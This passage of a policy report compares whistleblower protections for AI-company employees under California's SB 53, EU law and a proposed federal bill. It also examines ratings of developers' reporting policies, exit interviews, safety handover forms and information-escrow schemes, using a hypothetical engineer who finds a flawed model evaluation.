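The list has very likely grown since. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance document for SB 53, so it is at least preparing to meet the law's requirements. Google and Meta have far more than enough revenue, so SB 53 applies to either company once it has begun to train one model above the law's computing-power threshold. That seems likely to have happened by now, but outsiders can seldom confirm it because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Employees may not be able to confirm it either, though they need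 to know it before deciding whether it is safe to speak. A developer that learns to train models more efficiently could also build a dangerous one without crossing the threshold.

### European law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. If Ruth worked in Dublin, she could argue that a badly scored hacking test breached this duty.

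The directive covers far more people than California's law. OpenAI's EU appendix lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone make a report, among others. A former employee with a specific fact to report is therefore much better protected in Europe than under the rest of OpenAI's policy.

European law can even protect someone who goes to the press. According to the appendix, she may be protected if she has already reported the problem and nobody took proper action in time, if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger, or if she reasonably expects that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. With nine days before a release, Ruth might try to rely on imminent danger. That would be risky, since she can't show that the model is dangerous without a second run.

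The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, so it doesn't cover every warning about a danger. It helps an engineer in San Francisco much less than one in the EU, because an American court would normally hear a dispute about her dismissal.

### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector employees who report dangers from AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create one. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

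Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by August 2026. That month, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. If the current Congress doesn't pass the protections before it ends on 3 January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Under the bill, an employee could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security without identifying a broken law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. They give the example of the Hugging Face break-in, where it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee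 if she had seen it coming and warned the government.

The table compares the three sets of rules:

| | California | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026, for breaches of the AI Act | No |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only catastrophic risks, and only for covered employees | No | Yes, with a condition |
| Contractors | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
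| Former employees | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Telling the press | No | In limited circumstances | No |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object that it covers a danger only if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Suppose Ruth reports the time limit and her company reruns five of the forty-one tasks. If the company later dismisses her, it can argue that it responded and that the law therefore never protected her report. Courts could take years to settle what counts as an appropriate response.

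Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill covers violations of federal law but not of state AI laws. Ruth's best argument in California, that the company published a misleading statement, might not help her under the bill. She would then have to rely on the danger itself, which is harder to prove. The bill would often not cover staff at outside evaluators either, since many of them have no contract with the developer whose models they test.

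An employee who wins under the bill could get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, but courts have not settled whether she could recover unvested shares. Suppose Ruth earns $300,000 a year, loses her job and $1.6 million in unvested shares in her tenth month, and wins a year later. She would get $600,000 in double pay but might not recover the shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and to allow fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with California's $10,000.

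A separate House proposal could remove some existing protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has its own section against retaliation. If the final wording overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules, staff would gain a federal right to sue, but they could lose the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the reports to directors. Those routine duties may do more to preserve what Ruth knows than a right she can use only after someone has punished her.

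### How outsiders grade the policies

AIWI rates six developers on how open they are about their reporting systems. A company reaches Level 0 if it discloses that it has a policy, Level 1 if it publishes the policy in enough detail for others to judge it, and Level 2 if it publishes evidence of results. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are at Level 0. OpenAI is at Level 1. AIWI still lists Anthropic at Level 0 in its table, although in a December 2025 article it counted Anthropic as the second company to publish its policy. The limited scope of Anthropic's policy may explain this.

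These levels measure openness, so a company could reach Level 1 even if the policy it published was bad. AIWI, with help from outside lawyers and academics, has separately assessed the quality of OpenAI's rules against standards from Transparency International and the EU directive. In a preliminary review, AIWI found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The main gaps were the lack of an appeal and uncertainty about how independent Compliance is and whether an employee could enforce the company's promises in court. Only the EU appendix requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI reveals her identity more widely.

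The Future of Life Institute also scores developers' whistleblowing policies, partly from the companies' own survey answers. It asks, for instance, whether the policy is public and who can receive reports. What it calls an "ombudsperson channel" is a hotline, so a high mark on one item needs checking against the Institute's definition.

Both organizations mostly grade documents because little other evidence is available. None of the six developers publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic has come closest, by informally giving METR some information about how staff use its system. It has also committed to monitoring compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, but it hasn't promised to publish the results. Publishing statistics on reports is fairly ordinary elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published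 statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Suppose two developers have identical policies and each receives twenty safety reports in a year. One reruns six tests, and nineteen of the people who reported still work there a year later. The other reruns none, and eight of the twenty have left. Anyone grading the policies would score the two developers equally, but an engineer deciding whether to report would want to know which one she worked for. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarize reports and responses for their directors every quarter, so publishing the totals would take little extra work.

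## Exit interviews and other ways to record what leavers know

After Ruth hands in her notice, the exit interview is her company's last routine chance to learn about the time limit. In these interviews, someone from human resources asks departing employees why they are leaving and what they thought of the job. Leavers often give cautious answers, and the usual questions have little to do with faulty tests.

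### What people say on the way out

In *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons people gave when they left with the reasons they gave about eighteen months later:

| Reason for leaving | At the exit interview | Eighteen months later |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 38% | 12% |
| Supervision | 4% | 24% |

Pay is a convenient reason to give for leaving, since it blames nobody at the company. But the later answers aren't necessarily the true ones. Someone who has since worked for a better boss may judge the old one more harshly than she did at the time.

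J. R. Hinrichs studied the resignations of professional employees over three successive years. The reasons managers recorded in exit interviews did not correlate significantly with those in questionnaires the company mailed later, according to Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*. eWeek reported on an analysis of 19,700 surveys of former employees, in which 88 percent gave reasons other than pay for leaving. Nine in ten managers thought people had left over pay.

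ADP's *Insights to help ignite the power of your people* (2019) cites a more reassuring result from Brooks Holtom, a professor at Georgetown University. Three to six months after their exit interviews, former employees gave the same top three reasons for leaving 90 percent of the time. This consistency doesn't show that their answers were honest, because someone who gives a polite reason in an exit interview may well repeat it months later.

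To test which subjects people avoid in exit interviews, Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees how they felt about twelve aspects of their work and how much of those feelings they would express, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). People who felt relatively negative about their immediate supervisor averaged 3.48, compared with 4.26 for the others. The gap was similar for company rules and policies, but it was not statistically significant for pay. The people who could tell the company most about problems with supervisors and policies therefore expected to hold back more than others did. However, they were only predicting what they would do, and even they expected to say a fair amount.

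Leavers have good reasons to be cautious. Ruth may need a reference from the director she would be criticizing. She may want to keep her friends on the test team, or come back one day. She also gains very little by being frank, since she won't be there to benefit from a better test.

Human resources staff seem less worried about leavers' honesty than researchers are. In *Human Resource Practitioners’ Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns surveyed 57 of them in Australia, recruited through a chain of contacts. About 90 percent thought leavers were at least somewhat honest. Most held the interview on the employee's last day, and it usually took half an hour or less. Of those who answered a question about results, 61 percent didn't know of any change in policy or procedure that had come from an exit interview.

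*Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared hospital exit interviews with a study that followed both nurses who resigned and nurses who stayed. Exit interviews cover only nurses who leave. If 60 percent of them complain about night shifts, perhaps 60 percent of the remaining nurses would too, in which case night shifts don't explain the departures.

This matters much more to an employer that wants to reduce turnover than to one that wants to find a faulty test. The forty-one tasks need a second run whether Ruth left because of them or for a shorter commute. An interviewer concerned with safety would ask her what she would check if she were staying.

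### A later interview and a written handover

An outside interviewer could speak to Ruth again once she no longer depends on her old boss. Before she leaves, she gives a private phone number, and the company gives her written permission to discuss confidential work with that interviewer. He calls about six months after she leaves. He tells the company about themes that several leavers have raised, but passes on any specific safety concern of hers only if she agrees.

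By then she may speak more freely, but she can't open the logs, and she may remember "forty-one of ninety" as "about half". The model has also been in use for months. So the company needs to collect the facts before she goes, even if it waits to ask about her boss.

It could do that with a written safety handover to the board's safety committee:

1. On the day Ruth gives notice, she receives a short form. It asks what she would recheck, which records would show whether she is right, whom she has told, and what would prove her wrong.
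2. She fills it in while she can still open the logs, and sends it to the committee without going through her manager.
3. The committee assigns someone outside the test team to check anything specific.
4. That person sends the result to Ruth's private address, leaving out anything she no longer has a right to know.

Everyone leaving a safety-related job should get the exit form, so that filling it in doesn't look like an accusation. They should also be free to leave it blank. If the company made them sign a statement that they had no concerns, it could use the statement against them later.

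The workload would be small. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 15 percent leave each year, and a tenth of those leavers worked on something related to safety. The committee would receive 75 forms a year. If one in ten contained something to check, the committee would have seven or eight cases a year.

Dismissed employees need the form too, and they may lose access to their files within minutes. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues in effect wrote their own handover in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They recommended, among other things, that AI developers avoid changes that would make their models even harder to monitor. They also asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff, which made it unsuitable for confidential details about a particular system that a private form could include.

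### Reporting after the last day

Ruth may not recognize a problem until she has left. In August she might read that another developer had found a scoring fault in its tests, and remember something odd about her own tests. She then needs a reporting line that accepts new reports from former staff, and a policy that says it does.

Callisto, a nonprofit that serves survivors of sexual assault at American universities, has faced a similar problem. People sign up with a university email address. Callisto says they can keep using their accounts after they leave, but they can't open a new one once they lose the address. An AI developer could avoid that gap by giving everyone who leaves in the same year the same access code. A former employee could then show that she had worked there without revealing who she was.

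The company should also promise not to punish a former employee for reporting, for instance by giving her a bad reference or excluding her from a share sale.

### Information escrow

Some leavers will speak only if somebody else does. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a solution, mainly for reports of sexual harassment. The first person to accuse a harasser risks standing alone, so each victim may wait for another to go first. With an escrow, a third party keeps the reports sealed until a set number of them name the same person. A victim who deposits a report doesn't know whether hers is the first.

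Ayres and Unkovic tested the idea in a simple simulation, using guesses they gathered informally from professors and students. When 10 percent of victims would complain on their own, an escrow raised the chance of an investigation into a harassing professor from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. When 70 percent would complain on their own, it lowered the chance from 94.6 to 93.8 percent, because some victims who would have complained put their reports in escrow instead, and those reports were never matched.

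The main drawback is that many reports go unmatched. In the first simulation, nearly three-quarters of deposits never matched when the trigger was two reports, and 97 percent never matched when it was three. Ayres and Unkovic therefore preferred a trigger of two. They would also let a depositor turn her sealed report into an ordinary complaint at any time. She could not withdraw it for a year or two, to discourage people from depositing a report just to find out whether anyone else had.

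#### Three leavers and one test

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Mei all leave, each knowing only part of what went wrong. An independent escrow agent asks each depositor to name the model and the test, then describe the problem.

| Date | Sealed report | With a trigger of two | With a trigger of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Ruth: a time limit stopped forty-one tasks | Stays sealed | Stays sealed |
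| 3 July | Omar: the scoring program counts unfinished tasks as failures | The board's safety committee gets both reports | Both stay sealed |
| 20 October | Mei: the summary for the leadership left out the unfinished tasks | The committee gets Mei's report too | The committee gets all three |

With a trigger of two, the committee can see in July that the score may be too low, and it learns in October that the leadership may not have known. Neither report arrives before the release. If Omar and Mei never deposit anything, Ruth's report stays sealed until she asks the agent to send it on its own.

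A false match could occur if Omar reported a different problem, such as that the model had already seen some of the hacking tasks during training. He and Ruth would still have named the same model and test, so a computer would match their reports and release both. But Omar's complaint implies that the score is too high, while Ruth's implies that it is too low. Each of them would then have made an accusation alone, which they had used the escrow to avoid.

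Ayres and Unkovic would have a person read apparent matches and hold back poor ones. Depositors would then have to trust that person with their secrets. Even a careful reader could miss that Ruth and Omar had both heard about the time limit from Mei, and the committee would then mistake one source for two. A real match could also go unnoticed if Ruth files her report under "hacking test" and Omar files his under "scoring software".

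#### How Callisto works

Callisto asks a survivor for the state where the incident happened, her contact details, and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. If another survivor enters the same identifier, a lawyer reviews the match and contacts each survivor separately. The survivors then decide what to do. They have more control than under the system Ayres and Unkovic preferred, in which the agent would forward matched complaints automatically.

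*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) explains how encryption keeps unmatched entries secret. In simplified form, every entry about the same perpetrator supplies a point on the same hidden line, and the key is the height at which that line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, so the key is 7. The first entry supplies the point (1, 10). Nobody can work out the key from that point alone, because countless lines pass through it. A second entry supplies (4, 19). The slope must be (19 − 10)/(4 − 1) = 3, so the line crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7, and the lawyer can open both entries.

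Callisto's staff never have a key to the identifying details, so they couldn't produce them in readable form if a court demanded them. The lawyers can read matched entries, but lawyer-client privilege is meant to protect those entries.

Callisto says that 15 percent of entries in a two-year pilot led to a match. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that assailants often enter their own social media handles, so a lawyer checks the entries before telling anyone about a match. A manager at an AI developer might similarly file a false report to find out whether anyone had accused him.

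An escrow also has to keep operating for as long as it holds reports. Callisto announced that it had restored all its tools after donors helped it through a funding crisis. Its users' data had stayed encrypted throughout, but an escrow can't match a report to a second one if nobody can file the second.

Callisto's method would be hard to apply to technical faults, because a fault such as a time limit has no unique identifier like a phone number, and two engineers may describe it quite differently. Ruth's claim doesn't need a second witness, so sealing it would only delay checking it. An escrow would suit her better if her director had privately asked her to delete a sentence from the summary. It would then be her word against his, and a similar, independent report from Omar would help a great deal.

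### Outside advisers and evaluators

Ruth may prefer to talk to someone outside the company. AIWI can't open the log, but it accepts messages through Signal, encrypted email and a form on the Tor network, which hides where a message comes from. It also offers interviews to people at the leading developers. She can describe her worries in general terms, or put a question to experts through its Third Opinion service. AIWI says it won't use its survey of AI employees to rank their companies.

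OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. If an evaluator working inside the company can see the test records, Ruth only has to suggest that the evaluator count the unfinished tasks, without copying a file or taking anything out of the building.

What each listener can hear and pass on differs considerably:

| Listener | What Ruth can say | What the listener can do |
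|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Trade secrets, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Advise her, and contact others if she agrees |
| AIWI | Worries and questions without confidential details | Find experts to answer her, and publish general findings |
| An evaluator with employee-like access | Whatever the company allows | Check the records, and report or publish what the agreement with the company permits |

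The evaluator's agreement should state whether former employees may contact it, whether it may take a concern to the board without naming the source, and what it may publish if the company does nothing. The dispute over contact with METR is a good reason to put this in writing. Even then, an evaluator that depends on the company for access may hesitate to embarrass it.

### Secrets, false accusations and lawsuits

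Companies worry that these arrangements would expose trade secrets. Security is at least as serious a concern, since spies and criminals would want a collection of reports about weaknesses at several AI developers. An escrow or outside interviewer can reduce both risks by recording where the evidence is and leaving it with the company. For example, Ruth could name the test and the date of the run without attaching the log. Callisto doesn't accept attachments either, because people had uploaded terabytes of data to drive up its costs.

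False accusations are harder to answer when they are old. Ayres and Unkovic point out that someone accused through an escrow might have only his memory to rebut a detailed account written years earlier. They suggest letting people deposit their own version of events in advance. At an AI developer, the man who set the time limit could write down his reasons when he set it, which would also help the next test team.

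Company lawyers may also object to creating records that an opponent could use in court. An independent escrow partly avoids this, because the employer doesn't know about a report until the agent releases it. But Ayres and Unkovic thought employers might still fear that courts would see unopened reports as a sign of indifference. A handover to the board creates a more obvious problem, because the company can no longer say it wasn't told about the time limit.

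That makes the handover harder to ignore, and a company that reran the test would have a record in its favor. The company could ask its lawyers to collect the forms, in the hope that lawyer-client privilege would keep them out of court. But privilege wouldn't cover the test logs. And if the lawyers kept the forms to themselves, the engineers who could rerun the test would never see them.
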